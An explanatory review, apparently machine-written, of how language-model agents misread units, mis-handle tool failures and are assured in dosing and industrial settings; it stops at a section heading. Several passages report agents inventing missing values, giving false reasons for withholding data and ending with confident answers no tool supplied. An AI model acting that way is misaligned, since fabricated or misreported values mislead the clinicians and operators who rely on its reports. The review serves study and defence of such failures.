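# Assurance of language-model agents in safety-critical physical applications

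## What are these agents, and what would it mean to assure one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in response to its input. A language-model agent uses such a model to work through a task in several steps, and can call software or equipment along the way. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reviews early systems that compute clinical risk scores, advise on cancer treatment and run chemistry robots. Ahn judges that these systems are now more than curiosities but not yet ready to work on their own as clinicians or scientists.

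A chatbot answers and stops, whereas an agent, as Ahn defines it, repeats a loop of choosing an action, observing the result and revising its next step until it reaches the goal. In many such systems, the model executes nothing itself. It uses a tool, such as a dose calculator, a simulator or a pump's control interface, by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives its inputs. A surrounding program, which Ahn calls the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives before its next step. The model therefore receives information about the outside world only through the harness. An operator can also use the harness to set permissions, keep logs or refuse a request.

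### One task from start to finish

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to prepare a painkiller for a child. The doctor has ordered 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the drug comes in ampoules of 10 mg per millilitre.

The agent has to find the child's weight in a record that may hold several, such as 20 from this morning and 16 from last year. It has to note the unit, because a scale that reports in pounds would show 44 for the same child. It has to choose a tool, because the hospital may offer one calculator for doses by weight and another for doses by body surface area. It fills in the inputs and the harness runs the calculator, which returns a dose of 2 mg and a volume of 0.2 mL. The agent then has to interpret the result by picking the number that the next step needs. Finally, it acts by entering 0.2 mL in an order or a pump. If it picked 2 instead, the child would get 2 mL, which holds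 20 mg, ten times the intended dose, even though every figure the agent received was correct.

People make this kind of mistake too. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, a review of paediatric prescribing, gives the example of adrenaline. The dose is 0.01 mL per kilogram of a 1:1,000 solution into muscle, or 0.1 mL per kilogram of a 1:10,000 solution into a vein. Both contain the same amount of drug, but a patient given the larger volume of the stronger solution gets ten times too much, which can be fatal.

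The steps are much the same outside medicine. An agent that helps design a steel beam takes a load from a drawing, notes whether it is in kilonewtons or pounds-force, picks a simulation program, enters the load, reads the stress and proposes a beam.

### Advising, drafting and acting alone

The harm a mistake can do depends a good deal on who takes the last step. For example, an agent that advises gives a nurse a figure, and the nurse programs the pump. An agent that drafts prepares the pump setting and waits for the nurse to confirm it. An agent that acts alone programs the pump itself.

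Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For present-day agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator (who directs everything), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (who can only watch). The name "approver" is slightly misleading, because at that level the agent asks for consent only in situations that someone has marked as risky beforehand. An agent that needs a nurse's confirmation before every pump setting is less autonomous than an approver-level agent.

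Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, not a by-product of skill. A designer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has few powers and high autonomy. Both matter for risk, but Ahn emphasizes powers, distinguishing between choosing among approved clinical calculators and writing orders or changing a treatment plan.

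Errors with physical effects are more serious for two reasons. The harm may be irreversible; for example, nobody can take back a drug once it has been injected into a vein. There may also be very little time to correct the error. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a 2022 incident in which a chess-playing robot made its move before a child had pulled back his hand, and broke his finger. Nothing in that account depends on a language model, but an agent that controls a machine has the same few tenths of a second in which to correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three features of a deployment that affect how bad an outcome can get: the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, the channels through which it can affect them, and its permissions. That passage concerns AI that escapes human control, but the same features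 govern how much harm an ordinary error can do.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pump set to deliver ten times the intended dose. It is not yet harm, because someone may notice before the drug flows. To weigh a hazard one needs its frequency (how often it arises), its severity (how bad the harm is if it follows) and its detectability (how likely someone or something is to catch it in time). Together they give

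risk = frequency × severity × (1 − probability of catching the error in time).

The first two factors make up the classical formula, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). The third should be a separate factor because it varies so much between settings. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 errors in South Korea, of which pharmacists or patients intercepted 88.3% before anyone took the drug. By contrast, *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* counts 269 chemotherapy orders with a wrong dose in a Mexican hospital, of which 255 continued through the medication system. The Korean figure is probably too high, since a database of incident reports holds only errors that somebody noticed.

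An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 doses. It makes a five per cent error in 200 of them, with severity 1, and staff catch half of these errors. In 2 doses it is off by a factor of ten, with severity 1,000, and staff catch only one in ten of these errors because 2 mL is an ordinary volume. The small errors contribute 200 × 1 × 0.5 = 100 units of risk. The tenfold errors are a hundred times rarer but contribute 2 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 1,800 units, eighteen times as much. An automatic limit that caught 99 in 100 of the tenfold errors would reduce their contribution to 20 units without improving the agent.

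Which errors matter more depends on the severity scale, which is a matter of judgement. The tenfold errors dominate as long as one of them counts for more than about 56 small ones. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested agents on web research and customer service, gave the mildest violations a weight of 0.25 and the gravest a weight of 1. That ratio of four may suit refunds and bookings, but it would be badly wrong for an infusion pump, because the small errors would outweigh the overdoses by 100 to about 7.

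### What assurance asks for

The US standards agency NIST, following an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". "This agent is safe" is too vague to serve as such a claim. A usable claim could be that on this children's ward, with this calculator and this pump, fewer than one dose in a million reaches a patient at more than twice the intended amount. Evidence for or against a claim like this comes from three activities.

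Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. The US Food and Drug Administration's definition, quoted by the Johner Institute, calls for "objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Engineers can verify a dose calculator because they can write down what it must compute and check that it does. Verifying a whole agent is harder. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that take spoken or written instructions, points out that hazard analysis normally starts from a fixed list of functions, and a machine that accepts open-ended requests has no such list. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the specification can also be wrong. If it was written for adults and caps every single dose at 20 mg, the child's tenfold overdose complies with it.

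Testing involves observing the agent's behavior on a sample of cases. It needs no complete specification and exercises the model, the harness and the tools together, but it supports conclusions only about cases like those sampled. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. This seems right for an agent free to attempt anything, but the argument is weaker where designers confine the agent to a few tools and a narrow range of doses.

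Monitoring measures how the agent behaves in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, count any measurement as monitoring if it is made once a system is at least partly in operation. They argue that monitoring is needed even after pre-release testing because controlled environments leave out much of what happens in real use, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions.

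### Why average accuracy is not a safety figure

Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. In the invented example, that share is 97.98%. Removing all the small errors would raise it to 99.98% but reduce the risk by only about a twentieth. Removing the two tenfold errors instead would raise accuracy only to 98.00% but eliminate about 95% of the risk. A developer trying to raise accuracy would therefore fix the small errors first and leave most of the risk in place.

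An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth is 90% accurate, and so is an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. Users can learn to keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, whereas the second may fail on any task. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that consistency remained low and that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. None of their tasks had physical effects, but the most common violation in the customer-service test was a wrong charge or refund, the test's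 closest equivalent to a wrong dose. Aviation, by contrast, sets its target for the harmful outcome itself, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Medicine offers a more direct comparison. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice, scoring their advice against specialists' ratings of the possible actions. Models of this kind had already reached the ceiling of the standard tests of medical knowledge, but the tested systems' advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. These figures assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

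### Where a wrong number comes from

A wrong dose can have different causes. In a reading error, the agent takes a wrong value, unit, date or category from its source and passes it on. In a tool-choice error, the agent calls a tool that does not fit the task or fails to call one that it needs. In a tool fault, a tool returns a wrong result, or none, despite correct inputs. These errors need different remedies. Checking the child's weight against a plausible range does not detect a wrong formula in the calculator, and a correct calculator still returns a wrong dose if the agent misreads the weight.

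| Step | What can go wrong in the example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the value | The agent takes last year's weight | Reading error |
| Note its unit | The agent treats 44 pounds as 44 kilograms | Reading error |
| Choose the tool | The agent picks the surface-area calculator, or does the sum without a tool | Tool-choice error |
| Fill in the inputs | The agent enters 100 micrograms as 100 milligrams | Reading error |
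| Run the tool | The calculator applies a wrong formula, or returns nothing | Tool fault |
| Interpret the result | The agent uses the 2 (milligrams) as a volume | Reading error |
| Act | The pump accepts the right setting and delivers another | Tool fault |

Agents make reading errors late in a task as well as early because they also have to read the output of their tools. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents built on open models, describes agents that take the wrong value from a long or badly structured output and use it in later calls, even though the output contained the right one.

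Researchers classify these failures differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports one scheme that separates wrong tools, wrong inputs, failures in execution and misread outputs. Wrong inputs and misread outputs are both reading errors in the sense used here. The same review also reports that when a request lacks a value the tool requires, models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking. This case belongs with reading errors in practice because a sound tool receives a wrong number, although the agent hasn't strictly misread anything. *ToolFailBench* (2026) adds agents that call the right tool and then ignore its output, which has much the same effect as not calling it.

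Telling the kinds of error apart requires the log of tool calls as well as the final number. A dose of 4.4 mg for the child could come from an agent that read pounds as kilograms or from a calculator that converts units wrongly. If the log shows the right inputs and a wrong result, the tool is at fault. If the inputs were already wrong, the error began before the call, though the tool's design may share the blame. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), which examines how agents fill in tool inputs, concludes that tools should return their results in a well-organised and uniform format.

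## How does an agent misread a value or a unit?

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys work poorly usually needs a smaller dose. Doctors and pharmacists often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. Besides age and weight, it uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys clear it too slowly. For a man, the estimated clearance in millilitres per minute (mL/min) is

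clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). For a man of 87 who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, this gives 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 2,544 / 100.8, or about 25 mL/min. Healthy young adults have around 100 or more, so he needs reduced doses of many drugs.

His record may give the same measurements in other units, with his weight as 106 lb and his creatinine as 124 micromoles per litre (µmol/L), the unit that many European laboratories use. An agent that enters 124 as if it were mg/dL gets 2,544 / 8,928, or about 0.3 mL/min. That would mean practically no kidney function, and a pharmacist would notice the error at once. An agent that enters 106 as if it were kilograms gets 5,618 / 100.8, or about 56 mL/min, which is an ordinary figure for an old man. If the drug's instructions call for half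 the dose below 30 mL/min, the weight error means he gets the full dose, twice what he should. If the dose also depends on weight, the wrong 106 enters the calculation a second time and he gets about 4.4 times the right amount.

The weight error is more dangerous than the creatinine error, even though it is a factor of only 2.2 rather than 89, because the wrong weight is more likely to look plausible. If adults weigh between about 40 and 160 kg, reading pounds as kilograms gives a believable weight for anyone under about 73 kg. Creatinine also varies a good deal between patients, but when the agent confuses the units, even a low level of 0.5 mg/dL becomes 44 mg/dL, which hardly any patient has.

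A wrong result that comes with no error message and looks plausible is a silent failure. The table gives several for the same man.

| What goes wrong | Value entered | Result (mL/min) | How the result looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 kg, 1.4 mg/dL | 25 | Correct |
| Agent takes µmol/L for mg/dL | Creatinine 124 | 0.3 | Absurd |
| Agent takes pounds for kilograms | Weight 106 | 56 | Ordinary |
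| Agent takes kilograms for pounds and converts them | Weight 21.8 | 11 | Ordinary for failing kidneys |
| Agent multiplies pounds by 2.2 instead of dividing | Weight 234 | 123 | Too good for a man of 87 |
| Agent uses last year's creatinine | Creatinine 0.9 | 39 | Ordinary |
| Agent finds no weight and invents one | Weight 70 | 37 | Ordinary |

### A correct number in the wrong place

Some reading errors don't involve units. A hospital record holds a creatinine value for every blood test the patient has had, so an agent may use last year's 0.9 instead of today's 1.4. Both are real results for that patient, and only the date shows the mistake. A value from the wrong patient is even harder to spot. An agent working through a ward list may still have the previous patient's results in its input when it starts on the next, and two patients can easily have similar values.

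Long records probably make this worse, although the evidence is indirect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that web agents that succeed on 40–50% of short tasks can fall below 10% when the same tasks are placed inside a longer history, even though the information they need is still there. The review attributes most of that drop to agents losing track of the task rather than failing to find the information, so the figures don't measure how often an agent picks the wrong entry from a list.

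An agent can also mistake what a number counts. A prescription for 300 mg per day in three doses means 100 mg at a time. An agent that takes 300 mg as the single dose gives 900 mg a day, three times the prescribed amount. If 300 mg is already the single dose and the agent divides it by three, the patient gets a third of the amount needed. The words "per day" may be in a column heading some distance from the number. Both readings are in milligrams, so an automatic test that the quantity is a mass does not detect the error. A similar error can occur with loads. A 6 m beam that carries 5 kilonewtons per metre carries 30 kilonewtons in total, and an agent that enters 5 as the total designs for a sixth of the actual load.

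Sometimes the value is missing and the agent invents one, such as 70 kg for a man nobody has weighed. One study covered in *Beyond the Leaderboard* attributes this to models learning by predicting the next piece of text. A filled-in field is usually a more likely continuation than a question. An invented weight is also likely to be typical, so it is hard to notice and especially inaccurate for an unusually light patient.

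An agent can also get every number right and miss a condition that the record only implies. A note such as "dialysis Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays" means that a machine is replacing much of the man's kidney function. Dialysis also lowers his creatinine, so the formula gives an acceptable-looking result that reflects the treatment more than his own kidney function. The formula's three inputs don't show that he is on dialysis. The formula also assumes that creatinine is steady. If his level rose from 0.9 to 1.4 overnight, his kidneys are working worse than 25 mL/min suggests, and the agent needs both results and their dates to detect this.

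### Lost labels and botched conversions

Units are often written apart from their numbers, in a table heading or a note in the corner of a drawing, and can be lost when software converts the page to plain text. The agent then has to infer the unit. The unit can also change. In some older documents, the µ in "µg" is a letter m in a special font, so copying the text turns 100 micrograms into 100 milligrams, a thousand times as much.

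Even when the weight is labeled with the right unit, the agent may skip the conversion. It may also convert a weight that was already in kilograms, which would make the dose too small, or do the conversion backwards. Multiplying the man's weight in pounds by 2.2 gives 234 kg, which should look odd to anyone who sees it. But if the agent reports only the final clearance of 123, a reader has to remember the man's age to notice the problem.

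People made these mistakes long before language models. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another team's software read it as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' figures were too small by that factor, and the spacecraft came in too low and broke up in the Martian atmosphere. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767, later nicknamed the Gimli Glider, ran out of fuel in mid-flight. The crews had measured the fuel in litres and needed kilograms, but they multiplied by 1.77, the weight of a litre in pounds, instead of about 0.8, its weight in kilograms. The aircraft left with less than half the fuel it needed. The pilots glided it to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

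*Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, an essay for software developers, points out that in both cases each number looked plausible in context. The errors resemble the one in the kidney example. A factor of 4.45 or 2.2 is large enough to destroy a spacecraft or empty a fuel tank, but small enough for the wrong number to pass as an ordinary value.

### Why the tool lets the number through

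Before a tool runs, the harness or the tool itself usually checks the call against a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs. A schema for the kidney calculator might require three numbers, named age, weight and creatinine. It would reject a call with the weight missing or entered as "unknown", but would accept a weight of either 106 or 48, because both are numbers and the schema doesn't specify kilograms.

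*Beyond the Leaderboard* describes an earlier study, ToolScan, that sorts tool-use errors into seven categories, including wrong input names, wrong data types (such as text where a number should be) and wrong values. A schema of this kind catches wrong names and data types but not wrong values. It may even encourage an agent to invent a value, one of the errors described above, because a call with an empty weight fails while a call with an invented weight succeeds.

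*Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* offers an explanation of why an agent would pick the wrong unit. Its main example is a refund tool. Many payment systems count money in cents, so a $42 refund must be entered as 4200, but much of the text that models learn from gives amounts in dollars. Both conventions appear many times in training text, and the model follows whichever one the surrounding text suggests, while the tool's own convention may appear only once, in a description thousands of words earlier. The essay offers no measurements, and its claim that models make this mistake "by default" seems too strong as a general claim, but the mechanism is believable.

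The essay's easiest remedy is to put the unit in the input's name, for example `weight_kg` instead of `weight`, so that the model has to write the unit immediately before the number. This should help an agent that has correctly read the man's weight as 106 lb but lost track of which unit the calculator takes. It doesn't help an agent that has already misread the record's unit as kilograms, because that agent will still write 106 after `weight_kg`.

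Ordinary tests of agents can miss these errors too. According to the same essay, most check that the agent chose the right tool, that the inputs fit the schema and that the task finished. A call with the weight in the wrong unit passes all three checks. If a second model grades the result, it may share the tendency that caused the error. A useful test needs an exact expected value and cases in which the request and the tool deliberately use different units.

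### What happens when a request needs converting

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Giskard, describes a similar test of 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received a request and a description of one made-up tool, and had to write the tool call. Plain requests gave the inputs in the form the tool needed. For conversion requests, the model had to change the inputs first, for example from pounds to kilograms or from a place name to a postal code. The test set, in English, French and Spanish, has 358 plain requests and 340 labelled "knowledge", which appear to be the conversions. The researchers also altered some plain requests by adding information or leaving out a value that the tool required.

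Average accuracy across the models fell significantly under each of these changes. It fell most when a required value was missing, because the models tended to make one up instead of withholding the call. Having to convert units also reduced accuracy, but by less. For dose calculator designers, this suggests that a blank field in the record deserves at least as much attention as a field in the wrong unit.

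The drop in accuracy on the conversion test cannot serve as an error rate for units, because the test mixes unit conversion with recall of facts. In the paper's printed example, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 km of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool needs map coordinates. The sample answer copies the 2.8 correctly but gives a point about 260 km from the town. That error is a failure to recall a fact, whereas converting pounds to kilograms takes one well-known factor.

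The scoring is also more lenient than a hospital would want. Le Jeune and colleagues count a number as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, so 50 kg would pass for a man who weighs 48 kg. If a number falls outside that range, a language model judges whether the two values are equivalent. An answer that confused pounds with kilograms would fall well outside the range, so its score would depend on the language model.

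All 17 models were older ones that answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. The follow-up, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, covers reasoning models and puts its results on invented and false content under the heading "Newer isn't always better". That part of the test also covers factual claims, so the heading isn't evidence that newer models convert units as badly as the older ones did. The arithmetic probably no longer gives newer models trouble, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They are more likely to miss that a conversion is needed. The same passage of the index adds that the models still can't reliably tell the time, which suggests another source of wrong numbers.

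### Reading gauges, tables and drawings

In a factory or an older hospital ward, the value an agent needs may be shown only by a needle on a dial. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeasureBench, a test built from 2,442 images of instruments such as pressure gauges, thermometers, measuring cylinders and water meters. Of these, 1,272 are photographs covering 26 types of instrument, and software generated the rest. Human annotators set a range of acceptable readings for each photograph, and a model's answer counted as correct only if it fell within that range and had the right unit.

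The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5 and 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini got 96.2% of the units right but only 30.7% of the values. The agent in the kidney example makes the opposite error, copying the number correctly but getting the unit wrong. Gemini scored 80.2% on digital displays, 31.5% on dials, 21.9% on straight scales such as rulers, and 3.8% on instruments that combine several displays.

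The models generally followed the right steps. They recognised the instrument, looked for the pointer and worked out the scale, but then misjudged the pointer's position by one small mark, for example reading 4.4 amperes instead of 4.5. An error of 2% is harmless for many purposes, so a score of 30% does not mean that 70% of the readings were dangerous. Other errors came from a bias toward particular answers and could be of any size. One large open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs, and a smaller model from the same family tended to give multiples of ten wherever the needle pointed. Lin and colleagues also found correct answers in which two mistakes had cancelled out, so even the low scores somewhat overstate the models' ability to read instruments.

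Letting models reason at length before answering brought little or no improvement, and detailed instructions on how to read each type of instrument raised Gemini's score only from 30.2% to 31.8%. This suggests that the models' errors came from imprecise vision rather than a lack of knowledge. Two programs built only to read dials did worse than Gemini on these images, and the better one reached 8.5% on real photographs. Both worked as expected on the images their makers had tested them on, so a dedicated program may still be the better choice in a plant with a few known gauges.

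Newer models read instruments much better on at least one test. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model for robots that inspect industrial sites and compared it with earlier models on this task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 23%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 67% and the new model 86%. The new model's score rose to 93% when it could also zoom in on the image, mark points on it and run a short program to calculate the needle's position between two marks on the gauge. At that rate, a robot that reads 100 gauges on its round would still get about seven wrong. The announcement gives neither the number of images nor the tolerance for a correct answer, so the 93% cannot be compared with MeasureBench's 30%.

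How accurately a model reads a gauge also depends on the camera angle and lighting, which a single score doesn't show. In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated images of clocks and gauges, varying the angle and lighting while keeping the reading fixed. The accuracy of the open models they tested dropped sharply as the view became more tilted or the light less even. To find out why, they examined how one small open model represents images internally. For a given dial, the most similar image in that representation showed the same reading only 77% of the time, and times as close as 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. Training aimed at this weakness raised the figure to 90%. A test on well-lit, head-on photographs therefore overstates how well an inspection robot will read a gauge from the side in a dim corridor.

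An agent reading a table or drawing also has to find the right number among many. *IndustryBench-MIPU* is a test built on images of products such as valves and circuit breakers, whose manufacturers spread specifications over tables, nameplates and technical drawings. An agent may need the pressure rating from one image and the model number it applies to from another. If it reads one row too low in the table, it returns the rating for a different valve. A drawing may state only once, in a corner, that all dimensions are in inches, and an agent that receives only an enlarged detail doesn't see the note.

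Moving needles are even harder to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed three instruments while a machine moved their pointers at known speeds, and gave the 54 videos to GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A model passed if its readings were within 5% of the true values on average and closely followed their rise and fall. All the models failed in every setting, except GPT-5.4, which passed in two settings of one gauge. In ten repeated runs of one setting, Gemini 3 Flash was off by about 14% on average and failed each time. The conditions were easy by industrial standards, with steady lighting and pointers that changed direction at most once. The models read a digital clock in the same videos almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in following the pointer.

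Two patterns recurred in the wrong readings. Some rose or fell in steps while the pointer moved smoothly, and others did not change at all. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models examine a few still frames and repeat the last value in between. A wrongly constant reading is especially dangerous on a pressure gauge, because an operator normally takes it to mean that the pressure is steady.

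## How do tools fail, and does the agent notice?

A tool can return a wrong number even when the agent has read the record correctly. In the kidney example, a calculator with a bug could take the right weight and creatinine and return 56 mL/min instead of 25.

Some tool faults are obvious to the agent and others leave almost no trace.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
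| No answer | Nothing, or a note from the harness that the call timed out | Try again a few times, then use another tool or stop |
| Explicit error | A message such as "creatinine missing" | Correct the call if the message names a mistake, otherwise report the failure |
| Stale answer | Last month's creatinine as the "latest" value | Compare its date with today's |
| Truncated answer | The first 50 entries of a longer drug list | Compare the number of entries with the total and request the rest |
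| Plausible wrong answer | A clearance of 56 instead of 25 | Make a rough estimate, or use a calculator that other people built |
| Wrong description | Also 56, because the description asks for pounds and the formula expects kilograms | First run a case with a known answer |

Retrying a tool call is harmless when the agent is looking something up, but it can cause harm when the call triggers a physical action. If an agent tells a pump to deliver 2 mL and gets no reply, the pump may still have delivered the dose. Repeating the command could then double the dose, so the agent should first check what the pump has done.

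Silent faults are common in real software. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one misnamed search filter and returned the unfiltered count, up to 691 times too large, without a warning. Six databases returned fewer records than requested, also without an error, out of the 14 where this could be tested. In a hospital, an agent that asks for creatinine results "since Monday" under a misnamed filter could receive every result since the patient's first visit. This is a tool fault if the tool's manual gave the wrong name, but if the agent misspelled the right name, the agent made the first mistake and the database hid it by returning results without an error.

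### Errors with and without a message

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent faults, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 300 short arithmetic problems, each accompanied by a calculator's answer. In the "broken" condition, the answer had a changed digit, added or missing digits, or a flipped sign. Accuracy was then up to 47 percentage points lower than without a calculator, because the models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. A sentence warning that the tool could be wrong helped a good deal. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%.

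Whether the models noticed an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. This is a concern for doses, because an extra zero adds only one character but multiplies the dose by ten.

Later studies put the faults into more realistic tasks. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up single values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin, with tools that returned nothing usable. When the response carried an error status, the model never made up a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other in 45.3% of cases where "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 23.3% where the value was garbled, and 18.6% where it was out of date or unavailable. These counts include some answers that would mislead nobody, such as those that only repeated the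 garbled characters. An outdated haemoglobin value is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary result.

When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether the lookup had succeeded before answering, the overall rate in that test fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. This probably wouldn't help much when a calculator returns 56 instead of 25, because nothing in that response suggests the call failed.

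Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this harder case. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked through 24 tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and operating a vehicle. In each faulty run, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool was missing or an input had been renamed, or returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a silently wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect a wrong value.

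Versions of the models that reason before answering detected fewer faults than the standard versions, by 9 percentage points, though they changed their plans more often. Instructing two Claude models to check every result did not improve their detection of silent faults, which stayed at about 60%. Sun and colleagues had found that a similar warning helped, but their models judged one result at a time. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check is less effective when the model also has a plan to carry out.

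Silent faults had no clear effect on the final state of the files, bookings or vehicle that the agents worked on. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads affects its report rather than its actions on the environment. Such an error could still harm a patient if the report contains a dose and a nurse acts on it.

### Long tasks with unreliable tools

In a longer task, an agent can pass a wrong value from one tool to the next. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks, such as finding the status of a refund, that each need at least five tool calls. The benchmark has 1,665 tools, including 185 working ones and 925 variants whose descriptions warn of their defects. An agent sees only the tools that its searches return.

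In some runs, the researchers replaced tools that the agent needed. A replacement could return an error message, return a wrong value with no error message, or do a related but different job, which its description stated correctly. The agent always had at least one working way to reach the answer.

| Condition | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools replaced | 51.90% |
| One working route left | About 30% |
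| Only the longest route left | 11.36% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with no tools replaced, at 77.06%. The drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy doesn't measure the effect of silent faults alone, because the agent also had fewer working tools and sometimes a longer route. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the same tools each time and varied only the kind of fault, silent wrong values reduced accuracy the most in all four models they compared.

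One possible explanation is that agents used the returned value as an input to a later call after 42.2% of silent faults (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but never did this with an error message. Some of the faulty values were obviously wrong, such as the paper's example of a refund status of "tuna". Tools that did a different job caused little trouble and made up at most 3% of the replacements that agents called. The models can apparently avoid an unsuitable tool by reading its description, provided that the description is accurate.

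The models also failed in different ways. With tools replaced, GPT-5.4 ended about 81% of its failures by stating that it could not find the answer, while Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in about 72% of its failures. The accuracy score treats both as failures, but for a drug dose, admitting failure is much safer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar spread in another set of tasks. In runs with a fault, agents recovered correctly 19–68% of the time and ended with a confident answer that no tool had supplied 6–26% of the time. The failures usually began when an agent accepted the bad data on first contact, before any retry, so a limit on retries would not have prevented them.

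### Repairing a faulty call

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise and repair a faulty tool call. The test cases stop partway through a task, and many contain an error in the last step. The agent may have chosen an unsuitable tool, called one that does not exist, or entered a wrong input name or value. Other cases contain an external failure, such as a lost connection.

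GPT-4o scored highest overall among 14 models. It correctly judged whether the last tool call contained an error in 79% of cases and named the type of error in 70%. Its corrected calls used the right tool 86% of the time and the right inputs 80%. But after an outside failure, it properly repeated the call in only 21% of cases, compared with 63% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Recovery was much less common in complete tasks. On four existing benchmarks, GPT-4o recovered from between 17% and 54% of errors. These are older models, and the two sets of figures measure slightly different things, but the gap fits the contrast between Sun's and Kraishan's results, in which models did better when they had a single result to judge.

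An agent may use a tool's result even after being told of a fault. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count catalogue records that met two or three conditions, using a server that silently miscounted. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. The harness could expose the fault with extra queries, because the records that meet a condition and those that don't must add up to the total. A second model that saw the results of these queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

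A direct warning from the harness worked little better, with 70.1% of answers still wrong. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", 18.2% were wrong, although one model still gave a wrong count in 59% of runs. When the harness withheld the suspect value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. Three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, improved similarly, from 70.2% wrong without any safeguard to 0.5%. However, the agents then mostly gave no count, so in a hospital somebody would have to get the number another way.

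### Ignoring a tool that is right

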